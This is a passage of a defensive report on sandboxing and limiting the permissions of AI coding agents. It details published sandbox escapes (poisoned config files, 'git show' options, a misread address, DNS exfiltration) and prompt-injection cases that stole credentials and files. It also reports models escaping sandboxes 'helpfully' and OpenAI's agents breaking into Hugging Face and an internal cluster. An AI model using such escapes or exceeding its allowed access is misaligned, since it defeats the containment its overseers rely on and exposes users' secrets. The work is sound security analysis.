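A sandbox can stop a harmful action whether an attacker misled the agent or the agent misjudged its task. At PocketOS, restricting which files the agent could read might have hidden the Railway token. A network filter might have blocked the deletion request, unless the task needed Railway's API.

In January 2026, NVIDIA's red team published guidance that treats three controls as mandatory. The sandbox has to block connections to arbitrary addresses, so that a misled agent can't send data out or give an attacker remote access. It has to block writes outside the project folder, because some files there, such as a shell's start-up file, run automatically. It also has to block changes to the agent's configuration files, including those inside the project, because they can contain commands that run outside the sandbox.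 Under the guidance, a user can't approve an agent's change to a configuration file and has to make the change by hand.

NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the project but does not require it. Its priorities make sense as long as the network filter works, because a secret does less harm if it can't leave the machine.

### Operating-system rules

The lightest kind of sandbox is a set of rules that the operating system applies to a process and everything it starts. Claude Code and Codex use Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. If a sandboxed command tries to write outside the project, the kernel (the core of the operating system) blocks the write.

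A harness can also inspect a command before running it, but NVIDIA points out that the harness has no control over what the command starts afterwards. For example, a harness might approve a test run without detecting that one of the tests deletes files. The kernel applies the same rules to the test as to the command that launched it.

By default, a command that Codex runs on a laptop can write only to the project and temporary folders and has no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Some of the project stays read-only, including Git's own data and Codex's settings. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system, still in beta, that can also hide everything on the disk except the project and the system files that common tools need. If the operating system can't enforce the chosen rules, Codex refuses to run the command. This matters most on Windows, where the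 weaker of two sandbox modes can't enforce every combination of rules.

These rules slow commands very little and save the user time. Anthropic found that its sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use, because the agent no longer had to ask before acting inside the boundary.

A sandboxed program shares a kernel with the rest of the computer, so a kernel flaw could let it escape. The sandbox also depends on the harness to apply its rules. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that in Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. Persuasive injected text or a careless click can get that process to run a command without the sandbox. Anthropic has also seen its models escape a sandbox "helpfully" to finish a task, with no attacker involved.

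### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a program its own view of files and processes but normally shares the host's kernel. When Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat service, it uses a container on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic adds gVisor, a layer that handles most of the program's kernel requests so that fewer reach the host's kernel. Because the code runs on Anthropic's servers, it can't reach the user's computer, but the agent also can't work on the user's files or keep its own files between sessions. Anthropic has to trust gVisor and the network and login systems it built around the containers.

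On a developer's laptop, a container protects only what the developer leaves outside it. OpenAI publishes an example container for Codex with a firewall for outgoing connections, but warns that if Codex runs there without its own sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything inside the container, including Codex's credentials. Some container configurations prevent that sandbox from starting, which leaves the container as the only boundary.

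A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host. Anthropic chose this design for Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, because it can't expect office workers to judge shell commands. The virtual machine can access only the folder the user selected and Claude's settings folder. Two of its six isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still work if an attacker gained full control inside the virtual machine.

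This stronger isolation caused practical problems. The whole agent originally ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model onto the host and kept code execution inside, which it says had little effect on security. It also moved local connectors outside, partly because some of them need to reach databases on the host. Companies also complained that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now offers logs instead, but they arrive only after the event.

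Users of a virtual machine have to trust the hypervisor and choose carefully which folders to share. A misled agent in Cowork can still damage everything in the shared folder.

### Control over outgoing connections

Egress control limits the outside addresses a program can contact. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests to approved domains and prompts the user about new ones.

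Codex turns network access off by default. According to OpenAI, if a user enables it without also enabling the filtering proxy, commands have unrestricted network access. When active, the proxy also blocks addresses on the local machine and private network unless the user makes an exception. In OpenAI's cloud version, a setup phase can use the internet to install dependencies, and the agent then works offline by default.

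A company might want to filter an agent's outbound network traffic even if its model resists prompt injection well. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step asked the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model had little reason to treat the instructions as an attack because they came from the user. A filter that blocked the address would have stopped the theft regardless of who gave the instructions.

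The drawback is that someone has to approve every address a task needs. The filter also has to work correctly, and attackers must not be able to receive data through the approved services. Cowork's filter did not meet the second condition because it allowed connections to Anthropic's own API, which the product needs. A researcher hid instructions in a file in the user's folder, along with an API key for a separate account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account through the API.

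Approving a domain also approved everything the service behind it could do, but Anthropic had assumed that approval only determined where traffic could go. Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy that accepts requests to its API only if they carry the session's own token.

### Credentials kept outside

If a credential never enters the sandbox, no program inside can reveal it. Codex's cloud version gives configured secrets to the setup phase and removes them before the agent starts. This is simple, but the agent can't use the secrets.

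A proxy can instead add the credential to a request after the request leaves the sandbox. Tuttle (2026), in *Full Sandbox egress firewall now available on Hobby plan*, describes this feature in Vercel Sandbox, a service for running untrusted code. Cloudflare (2026) describes a similar feature of its own. A proxy normally can't read or change an encrypted web request, so Cloudflare creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox, and programs inside the sandbox accept its certificates as proof of a website's identity. The proxy can then impersonate the website, decrypt the request, add the credential and forward the request. The authority's private key stays outside the sandbox.

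The proxy can read the traffic it decrypts, so users have to trust it with more than they would a simple filter. Programs that accept only a website's usual certificate won't work through it. The agent can also still misuse a credential it can't see. If Larkspur's publishing credential sat behind such a proxy, a stranger's bug report could no longer make the agent leak it, but could still make the agent publish a release. Anthropic's proxy for GitHub reduces this risk by checking, for example, that the agent pushes only to the configured branch.

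### Files that a trusted program runs later

Most published escapes didn't break any of these layers. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports seven findings in two code editors, Cursor and Google's Antigravity, and two command-line agents, Codex and Gemini CLI. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run or load. Four involved ordinary-looking files in the project.

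| Product | What the agent wrote | What ran it outside the sandbox | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A replacement for the project's copy of the Python interpreter | The editor's Python extension, while looking for interpreters | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git settings in a folder not called `.git` | The editor's Git extension | Patched in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | A hook, a command that runs automatically at a set moment | The editor's hook system | Patched in 3.0.0 |
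| Antigravity | A task in the editor's project settings | The editor | Google downgraded the report |

An agent limited to the project folder can still affect the rest of the computer, because the folder contains settings that control what other programs run. Code editors treat these settings as safe because, until recently, a person normally wrote them. The vendors had assumed that limiting the agent to the folder would protect the rest of the computer.

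Google called the Antigravity flaw valid but difficult to exploit. It said that exploiting a second Antigravity flaw would require an attacker to deceive the user or get them to trust a repository containing a prompt injection. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* says that Google downgraded both reports "and moved on". That is a weak reason to downgrade a sandbox flaw, because developers routinely open unfamiliar repositories, and containing a misled agent is one of a sandbox's main purposes. The researchers also have an interest here, since their employer, Pillar Security, sells a product that watches for such handoffs.

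In Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI, the agent could reach the local socket that other programs use to control Docker, which runs containers. The Docker service behind that socket has broad access to the computer, so the agent could use it to do things the sandbox prohibited. Cohen and colleagues list the problem as fixed. A shared service also left a gap in the sandbox boundary in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

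The second flaw arose because Antigravity's macOS sandbox allowed everything except a list of forbidden operations, and the list missed some operating-system features that could start programs outside the sandbox. Pillar recommends the opposite, blocking everything except a list of permitted operations. A mistake in that list is more likely to break a legitimate tool, which the developer will notice, than to let an attacker out.

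### Commands trusted by name

Codex let the agent run certain commands without approval because it treated them as only displaying information. One was `git show`, which normally prints a past change but also has options that write files. In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) describes how an agent could use such an option to overwrite the repository's Git settings, after which another routine Git command would run a program named in those settings. OpenAI patched this in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty for a high-severity bug.

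The rule checked the command's name but not the options that determined what the command did. In its strictest approval mode, Codex now asks before running Git commands with options that write output or override settings. OpenAI also lets users write rules that allow or forbid running a command outside the sandbox based on how the command begins. Allowing a command this way is safe only if nothing that can follow the approved beginning is dangerous.

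Even a command parser can miss code that the shell will run. On Windows, Gemini CLI used PowerShell's own parser to list the commands in a line before deciding whether to allow it. According to Black Hat's *BadVibes* (2026), PowerShell can also run code through another language feature, which the parser doesn't list as a command. The check therefore covered only the harmless part of the line.

The same presentation lists reported flaws of this kind in more than ten coding agents, including four each in Claude Code and Amazon's Kiro, three in Cursor and two in Gemini CLI. These counts show that the mistake is common, but they can't be used to rank the products because they also depend on how hard researchers looked at each one. An operating-system sandbox limits the damage when a check on commands fails, so NVIDIA treats such checks as a supplement to the sandbox.

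### The settings file that didn't exist yet

Claude Code reads project settings from two files in a folder called `.claude`. On Linux, its sandbox left the folder writable but made one of the files read-only. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), the sandbox did not protect the other file, `settings.json`, if it was missing when the session began. Malicious code in the sandbox could create the file and add a hook, which would run with the user's full permissions the next time the user started Claude Code.

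Claude Code's sandbox protected files that were present at the start, on the assumption that a missing file couldn't do any harm. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-25725* says that version 2.1.2 protects `settings.json` whether or not it exists. CVELogic's *Claude Code has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* rates the flaw as high severity and notes that users with automatic updates received the fix. An assessment added to MITRE's record on 6 February 2026 lists no known exploitation.

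According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex protects its own settings folder "when it exists as a directory". The documentation doesn't specify whether an agent can create the folder if it is missing.

Anthropic also received three reports that Claude Code applied a project's settings before asking users whether they trusted the folder. A developer who opened a stranger's repository to review a pull request could run the stranger's hook before saying whether they trusted it. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it reads these settings.

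### When two programs read an address differently

A program in Claude Code's sandbox could get around the filter that limits which servers it may connect to. If the filter allowed any address ending in google.com, the program could request an address that started with the attacker's server and ended in google.com, with a special character between them that many programs treat as the end of the text. The filter checked the ending and approved the request, but the system that made the connection could read only the part before the character and connect to the attacker's server. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026) warned on 21 May that an attacker could combine this flaw with prompt injection to steal data.

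Aonan Guan, who had earlier published the Comment and Control attacks, found this flaw. According to SecurityWeek, he complained that Anthropic patched it silently, which would have given users of a pinned version no reason to update. Another researcher had found an earlier flaw in which the sandbox allowed all outgoing traffic under a setting meant to block it. Anthropic fixed that flaw on 26 November 2025.

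Vercel's filter has a similar problem with encrypted connections. According to Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, the filter reads the server name a program sends when it opens a connection, checks it against the approved domains, and then normally passes the traffic through without decrypting it. This uses fewer resources and is more private than Cloudflare's method. But some servers host many websites, and the encrypted request can name a different site from the one sent at the start. The filter can't detect this, so it relies on the server to reject the mismatched request. Vercel also leaves internet access unrestricted unless the user sets a policy.

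Other filters have not covered DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. A program can put a stolen secret into the name it looks up, and whoever runs the DNS server for that domain receives it. Docker Sandboxes checked web requests against its list of approved addresses but forwarded every DNS lookup, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026).

AWS declined to fix a comparable gap in its AgentCore service. According to VPN Central's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration*, BeyondTrust reported that programs in the service's Sandbox mode could communicate through DNS, and AWS said it would change the documentation to state that the mode permits DNS lookups. AWS recommends a different mode to customers who need stricter isolation. The documentation change would inform new customers, but existing customers who chose Sandbox mode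 to prevent data from leaving have to learn of the change and switch modes.

### Tying permission to the file instead of its name

Commey argues that many of these failures have one cause. A check approves a name, such as a file path or a command, and a later step applies the name to an object the check never examined. Suppose n is the name in a request and r(n, t) is the object it refers to at time t. An ordinary check decides whether to allow n at time t₁, and the action then affects r(n, t₂). This goes wrong if n is a misleading name for the object, or if the object changes between t₁ and t₂. Commey's design decides whether to allow r(n, t₁) and acts only if

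r(n, t₂) = r(n, t₁).

The Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC) design puts the agent in a sandbox where it can't even read the project it is working on. The agent can only send requests to a broker, a separate program that reads files, runs commands and contacts the network for it. Security engineers call this complete mediation because the agent can't bypass the broker's checks.

An agent might request `config.txt`, which is a link to `.env`, a file that often contains passwords. The broker follows the link and applies the rule for `.env`, which requires approval from a person, who sees a request to read `.env`. Before opening the file, the broker checks the file system's ID number for it and refuses the request if the number has changed. When the broker runs a program, the operating system applies the same path rules, or stricter ones, to that program.

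Commey tested a macOS prototype with 74 scripted attacks, assuming the attacker fully controlled the agent. For comparison, he built a sandbox that, like those in current products, restricts the commands an agent runs but not the agent process itself.

| Type of attack | Attacks | Succeeded against the ordinary sandbox | Succeeded against ZTAC | Held for a person by ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or changing files | 15 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
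| Running programs | 21 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Planting files that outside tools run | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Network | 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Forged or repeated requests | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct action by the agent process | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 74 | 56 | 2 | 14 |

The totals somewhat exaggerate the difference between the ordinary sandbox and ZTAC, because the last three types of attack, 21 attacks in all, target protections that the ordinary sandbox doesn't attempt to provide. Of the other 53 attacks, the ordinary sandbox failed to stop 35 and ZTAC failed to stop 2. Both attacks that got past ZTAC sent a secret to an approved address, one in encoded form and the other in two halves. ZTAC scans outgoing requests for recognisable secrets, but it can't recognise every encoding.

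A person decides whether to approve the 14 requests held for review. A tired reviewer who approved all of them could let 16 of the 74 attacks succeed.

The suite included the mechanisms of ten publicly disclosed incidents, among them several of Pillar's findings. The ordinary sandbox stopped four, while ZTAC blocked seven and held the other three for review. Commey recreated these incidents in his own test environment without running the affected products.

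In tests of ZTAC, removing the sandbox around the agent process let all ten direct attacks succeed, because the agent could ignore the broker. When programs started by the broker no longer had to follow the path rules, seven more attacks succeeded, even though those programs still couldn't write outside the project.

ZTAC added about 4 milliseconds to a simple request, most of it spent recording the request on disk. Starting Python took 26.4 milliseconds with ZTAC instead of 8.0. A developer would hardly notice these delays beside the time a model takes to answer. The loss of function is more serious, because ZTAC completed 43 of 46 single operations but only four of seven longer workflows, while the ordinary sandbox completed all of them. ZTAC failed to set up a separate Python environment, run a build that starts other programs, or commit every edited file in one step. Build tools start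 other programs constantly, so many projects couldn't use the prototype in its current form.

One author designed both ZTAC and the attacks used to test it, and all tests used one small Python project. No actual coding agent has run inside ZTAC, and ZTAC doesn't yet work on Linux, which most pipelines use.

### Repairable bugs, or too many links?

These failures could be ordinary bugs that vendors will fix over time. Vendors have fixed most of the reported flaws, and many of the repairs were small. Anthropic says that across its products the standard components, including the hypervisor and the system-call filters, did not fail, and that the flaws were in software it had written around them. On this view, vendors should rely on tested components, block everything they haven't allowed, and expect fewer escapes as their own code matures.

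Pillar is more pessimistic, arguing that an agent able to write the future inputs of other programs "was never sandboxed in the first place". A development tool exists to produce files that other programs run, so every editor extension, build tool and background service that reads the project is a possible way out of the sandbox.

Commey's work gives some support to both views. One design contained all ten incidents, which suggests that they don't require ten unrelated fixes. But while testing it, he found eight flaws in his own code, seven of them cases of the confusion between names and objects that he had set out to eliminate. In one, a script could write a file into a harmless folder and then rename the folder to one that the rules protected. He fixed all eight, but he says extending the tests kept turning up new ways to disguise an object. His rules for files that outside tools run are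 also a list of known cases, so each new tool may require another entry.

The two explanations fit different failures. The misread network address and the missing settings file were ordinary bugs that the vendor could fix once someone pointed them out. Attacks through files that configure other programs are harder to prevent, but NVIDIA's rule against changing agent configuration would stop some of them, and a vendor could extend the rule to editor and Git settings. The agent would then be unable to set up a project's editor, which is a real but tolerable loss.

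A sandbox cannot forbid edits to the project's code without defeating the purpose of a coding agent. If the agent edits a test, the developer's computer will run the edited test the next time she tests the project. OpenAI warns users that other tools may later execute what Codex writes, and Commey says that only a review of the change can catch this.

But a developer can run her own tools inside the sandbox too. NVIDIA recommends putting the whole editor there, along with everything it starts. If she also runs her tests there, a harmful file still runs, but it can't reach credentials elsewhere on her computer. Pillar's argument is therefore strongest for the usual arrangement, in which the agent's commands run inside a sandbox and the developer's tools run outside it on the same files. Moving those tools inside takes extra setup, and it protects only the credentials kept out of the sandbox.

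Buyers cannot easily judge how well a particular product's sandbox works. Willison (2026) complains that vendors rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly enough for users to know how far to trust them. He praises Anthropic's account as an exception, though Anthropic is describing its own products.

Larkspur's agent runs on a GitHub machine that is deleted after each job, and no editor there will open its files. But a later job can still use what the agent leaves in a shared cache, as happened at Cline, and the release includes any change that someone merges. A stricter sandbox around the agent would not prevent this if the publishing job accepted the agent's files without checking them.

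## How can an agent's permissions be cut down to its task?

A publishing job that takes files from an agent needs rules that still work after an attacker has misled the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, though it doesn't assume that models are malicious. Ordinary software outside the model should decide which of its actions go ahead, much as an operating system does with the programs it runs. These limits should hold whether a harmful request comes from an attacker, a mistake or a goal the developers never intended.

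Some parts of the system, which security engineers call the trusted computing base, still have to work correctly. They include the operating system, the sandbox, the written policy and the reference monitor, which is a program that checks each requested action against the policy. The broker in Commey's ZTAC design is a reference monitor. Developers can check a small monitor against an exact specification, which they can't do with a language model.

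### Five principles and eleven attacks

The paper takes five principles from older security research and uses them to classify eleven published attacks on AI products.

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that violated it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | A component gets only the permissions its task needs | 6 of 11 | The coding agent Devin had a tool that could open any network port to the public, including one that exposed all its files |
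| Tamper resistance | Untrusted parts can't change the trusted ones | 2 of 11 | The coding agent Amp could edit its own settings and add commands to the list that ran without approval |
| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every request, with no way around it | 3 of 11 | A command-line tool passed a model's output to the terminal without removing hidden control codes |
| Secure information flow | Secrets don't reach places that shouldn't have them | 11 of 11 | Claude Code could read a key from a project file and send it out in a DNS lookup |
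| Human weak link | The design allows for people who misread prompts or misconfigure rules | 2 of 11 | A web page got an agent to paste a hidden command into a terminal, a trick first used on people |

In the Claude Code attack, the harness required the user's approval before running many commands that could send data out. It made an exception for `ping`, which checks whether another machine answers. But `ping` first looks up the machine's name, and the agent could hide a key in that name. The rule's author had apparently considered the command's purpose but overlooked this lookup.

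All eleven attacks broke the principle of secure information flow, but only six involved excessive permissions, so narrower permissions alone wouldn't have prevented them all. In one case, ChatGPT's browsing agent copied personal details from a site where the user had signed in and pasted them into an attacker's page. The agent may have had good reasons to visit both sites, but not to carry data from one to the other.

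The counts don't show how common each failure is. Ten of the eleven attacks come from one researcher, Johann Rehberger, whose website is among the paper's listed affiliations, and most of them steal data. The classification is also a matter of judgement. For the attack on the code editor Cursor, the paper's text lists two more violated principles than its table does. Nobody has rebuilt the eleven products to follow the principles and see which attacks would fail.

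One objection is that a capable agent will find a hole in whatever confines it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had put their runs in separate sandboxes, but every run could reach the same package service. The agents used that service to pass messages between runs and to contact the internet, and they also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* blames this on a failure to apply the principles to a shared service, not on the principles themselves. That seems right, but defenders still have to find every such service before the agent does, which is hard.

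### Whose permissions does the agent use?

A coding agent can act with a developer's permissions or with its own. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends giving each agent a separate identity, a written purpose and a named human owner. When several agents share a credential, an investigator can't tell which one acted, and revoking the credential stops all of them. Microsoft also recommends logging the agent's identity, the role it used and the person it acted for, because otherwise a company may know which tool ran but not who authorised it.

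The security start-up Hacktron showed how much access an agent can inherit from an employee. Plumb (2026) reports in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that Hacktron's researchers started with a flaw in how OpenAI's public forum handled uploaded images. A mistake in OpenAI's sign-in system then let them take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in to the forum. One was an OpenAI employee who had connected Codex to the company's GitHub organisation. The researchers used that connection to open a harmless pull request in OpenAI's internal monorepo, a single repository holding the code of many projects.

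The hackers gained access in less than 72 hours. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*, they did so on 25 July 2026 and published their claim on 18 September. OpenAI reportedly fixed its part of the problem within 14 hours of the report and paid them $6,500.

The researchers took over a person's account, and Codex's connection gave them a way from that account to the source code. They did this without misleading the agent. They stopped without reading the code or trying to merge anything, so the case doesn't show that an attacker could have altered an OpenAI product.

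A separate identity for Codex would have helped only if OpenAI had given it less access than the employee had. Short-lived tokens probably wouldn't have helped much, because someone who controls the account can start another task and get a new token. GitHub's permissions apply to a whole repository, so a company can't let an agent read only one folder of a monorepo. Erik Avakian, a former government security chief whom Plumb interviewed, suggests keeping code from different trust boundaries in separate repositories. He advises companies to start their checks with the agent's credential and work out what it lets the agent read, change and connect to.

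Some products limit the permissions an agent can be given. Microsoft blocks administrators from giving agents many of the most powerful roles in Entra, its identity service, because those roles were designed for careful human administrators.

Official guidance is less specific. In May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, published joint advice with the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend introducing agents step by step, limiting them to low-risk tasks and strictly controlling their privileges, according to a summary by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026). Under this advice, Larkspur could start with an agent that sorts issues, but shouldn't let one publish releases.

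The US standards institute NIST is still at an early stage in its work on agent authorization. Its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), proposes developing practical examples that use existing standards. The draft received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST has published a summary of the comments and is still collecting more.

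### Smaller tokens and fewer tools

A valid credential gets an agent into a system, but it doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out. It can also allow much more than the task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that uses GitHub through a connector. With an older type of personal token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and it can use them in every repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools.

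A GitHub App can obtain a token that covers only selected repositories and permissions and expires after an hour. In January 2026, OpenAI limited Codex's access to GitHub tokens as part of fixing the flaw that BeyondTrust had reported.

If a token expires after an hour, a thief can't use it a week later, but a misled agent can still publish a release within seconds. Narrowing the token's scope limits the harm either could do. A token that can only read one public repository poses little risk even if it never expires. The problem at PocketOS was that the token's scope was too broad.

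Microsoft recommends separate roles or tools for reading and writing, and extra approval for deletions, exports and changes to privileges. On GitHub, a required review can stop an agent with write access from merging its own work. The review doesn't restrict what the agent can read, so it would not stop someone who stole the agent's account from reading private source code.

Tools need limits as well. Microsoft advises giving each agent a list of approved tools and having the services behind them recheck the agent's role on every call. In the GitInject tests, restricting tools stopped fewer than half of the attacks. The agent must not be able to edit the list, or an attacker can get it to do so, as happened with Amp. The list also has to limit what each tool may do. Devin's tool for opening ports was meant for testing, but nothing restricted it to harmless ports.

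An agent's permissions tend to grow with use. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent read access, later asks it to fix the problems it finds, and then grants more access than the new duty needs. Larkspur's maintainers did much the same when they kept adding duties to one job. Microsoft recommends giving an agent a small permanent role, with extra permissions that expire automatically when a particular piece of work ends. It also advises companies to review an agent's permissions together, because access to email, files and code can be more dangerous combined than separate.

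Most existing systems are far from limiting permissions to the task. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of 447,000 GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more permissions than they needed. They also cite a test of 11 language-model agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases. That is a good reason to remove the stronger tool instead of asking the model to avoid it. Microsoft, which sells identity products, gives no figures on how much its recommended measures reduce attacks or accidents.

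### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick way to spot a dangerous combination. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

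An agent that needs all three shouldn't work without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers sabotage, because B includes sensitive systems and C includes making changes. Larkspur's job has all three properties, since it reads strangers' text (A), holds a publishing credential (B) and can release a new version (C). Splitting it into two jobs could avoid this, because an issue-sorting job with no secrets would have only A and C, and a publishing job that read only what the maintainers had approved would have only B and C.

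Meta illustrates the rule with a hypothetical coding agent that can change a company's production systems. The agent would have B and C, so its developers would filter out any data whose authors they don't trust, and people would review cases where the filter blocks too much. Filtering would be difficult at Larkspur, where the agent needs to read the error messages and documentation of outside dependencies. The filter would also let through data from someone who had stolen a trusted author's account.

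An agent may switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. For example, it can search the internet first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Any planted instructions remain in its context, but it can no longer send the files to anyone.

The Rule of Two would have allowed the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. Nothing in Crane's account suggests that the agent had read a stranger's text, so it had only B (access to sensitive systems) and C (the ability to make changes). Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and says the rule should supplement least privilege rather than replace it.

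### Larkspur with two jobs

Larkspur's maintainers could split their job so that the model runs only in a reading job that can't read secrets, write to the repository, publish, or contact outside addresses. The model would read issue text, pull request text, changed files and dependency contents there. A proxy outside the job would connect it to the model provider and add the API key to its requests.

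The reading job produces only a verdict in a fixed form, with one of six labels, one of three recommendations about a change (accept, reject or ask a maintainer), and a yes or no to updating a dependency. An acting job holds the four powers and reads only the verdict. It is an ordinary script without a model, and it rejects any verdict that doesn't fit the form. GitHub supplies the number of the issue or pull request, so the model can't apply its verdict to a different one.

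The original job had 4 × 4 = 16 direct routes from an untrusted input to a power. The reading job has four inputs and no powers, and the acting job has four powers and no untrusted inputs:

4 × 0 + 0 × 4 = 0.

This holds only if the acting job never runs the proposed code. If it built the package, the changed files and the contents of dependencies would reach all four powers again, which would reopen eight of the sixteen routes. The maintainers therefore have to build the package in a separate job that has no credentials and let the acting job upload the finished file without opening it. The jobs also can't share a cache.

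An attacker who completely controls the reading job can choose among 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 verdicts. One verdict can carry at most

log₂ 36 ≈ 5.2 bits

of information. Suppose the model key did end up in the reading job, and suppose it contained 160 random bits. The attacker would need at least 31 runs to get it out through verdicts alone. With a single free-text field, one run could be enough.

A false verdict can still do considerable damage, depending on what the acting job does with it.

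| False verdict | If the script acts immediately | If a maintainer decides first |
|---|---|---|
| A security report gets the label "question" | The maintainers may overlook it | The same, unless they check labels |
| A flawed change gets "accept" | The script merges it, and the next release may contain it | A maintainer may trust the recommendation and merge it |
| A dependency update gets "yes" | Larkspur may adopt a poisoned version | The maintainer can wait or inspect the new version |

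The second row is the most serious. There are only three possible recommendations, but the pull request they refer to can contain any code. If "accept" triggers an automatic merge and release, a stranger who misleads the reader can still get harmful code to Larkspur's users. The maintainers should let "accept" do no more than move the change up their reading list.

The split also makes the agent less helpful. A volunteer who receives only a verdict doesn't learn which line is wrong. The maintainers could add a comment field for people to read, but a comment might mislead those readers, and the maintainers would have to keep it away from any other privileged agent. The agent also can't deliver a bug fix as a verdict, because a fix consists of new code. It could write one in the reading job, but someone would have to review the fix before any job with credentials used it.

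### Planning before reading

Several research designs are meant to preserve more of the agent's usefulness. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which separates the plan from the data within a single task. One model receives the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a short program of tool calls. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a date or an email address. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks each call against the policy before making it.

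An instruction hidden in a document can therefore change a value but can't add a step to the program. If a user asks CaMeL to send a report to the address in a document, an attacker who wrote the document may choose the address. The policy then has to block the message because of where the address came from.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as handling email and making bank transfers. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. AgentDojo missed most of the attacks that had worked in GitInject's live pipelines, but this matters less for CaMeL than for a model-based defence, because CaMeL's guarantee comes from how the interpreter works. The guarantee assumes that the interpreter and the policies are correct.

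The loss of seven percentage points may be a poor guide to coding work. An agent can plan a bank transfer from the user's request, but it can't plan the repair of a failing build until it has read the error. A program that has the agent read the log and then do whatever seems necessary would again let untrusted text control the agent's actions. CaMeL would suit Larkspur better for a weekly summary of issues than for bug fixes.

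### Rules on each tool call

Progent, from Shi and colleagues (2025), lets the agent plan as it goes but checks every tool call against written rules. A rule names a tool, sets conditions on the call's arguments, and allows or forbids the call. Larkspur could allow the labelling tool only for the issue that started the job and only with one of six labels. A program enforces the rules, so the model can't override them.

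Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and two other collections of attacks, and report that its rules reduced the success rate of attacks to 0% while the agents remained about as useful as before. The result is encouraging, but the tasks in a benchmark are known in advance, so it is easier to write rules for them than for Larkspur, whose maintainers don't know what next week's issue will require.

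Rules of this kind work best for tools that do one thing. The labelling tool takes a number and a label, and a program can easily check both. A shell command can be an entire program, and a check on its text can easily miss something, as happened in the sandbox failures involving `git show` and PowerShell. Replacing the shell with a few narrow tools makes the rules more reliable, but the agent can then do only what those tools allow.

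### Labels that follow the data

Tool rules apply to one call at a time, while information-flow control also tracks what happens to data after the agent has read it. The system labels each piece of data, for example as "secret" or "from a stranger", and passes those labels on to anything the agent produces from it. Larkspur could then forbid the agent to publish anything labeled "from a stranger", even if the agent's credentials would allow it.

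This works well in ordinary programs, where the system can follow individual values. A language model mixes everything in its context, and no one can yet say reliably which input influenced a particular sentence. The cautious solution is to give each output y all the labels of the inputs x₁ to xₙ that the model had before it:

L(y) = L(x₁) ∪ L(x₂) ∪ … ∪ L(xₙ).

Once Larkspur's agent has read one issue, everything it writes carries the stranger's label, so the rule blocks harmless actions along with harmful ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion.

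Costa and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) built Fides, a system that can delay the problem by storing untrusted text in a variable, which the agent handles without seeing its contents. This keeps the untrusted text out of the agent's context. On AgentDojo, Fides increased the range of tasks that an agent could complete securely. It helps less when the agent has to understand the text to choose its next step, as it usually does when fixing a bug.

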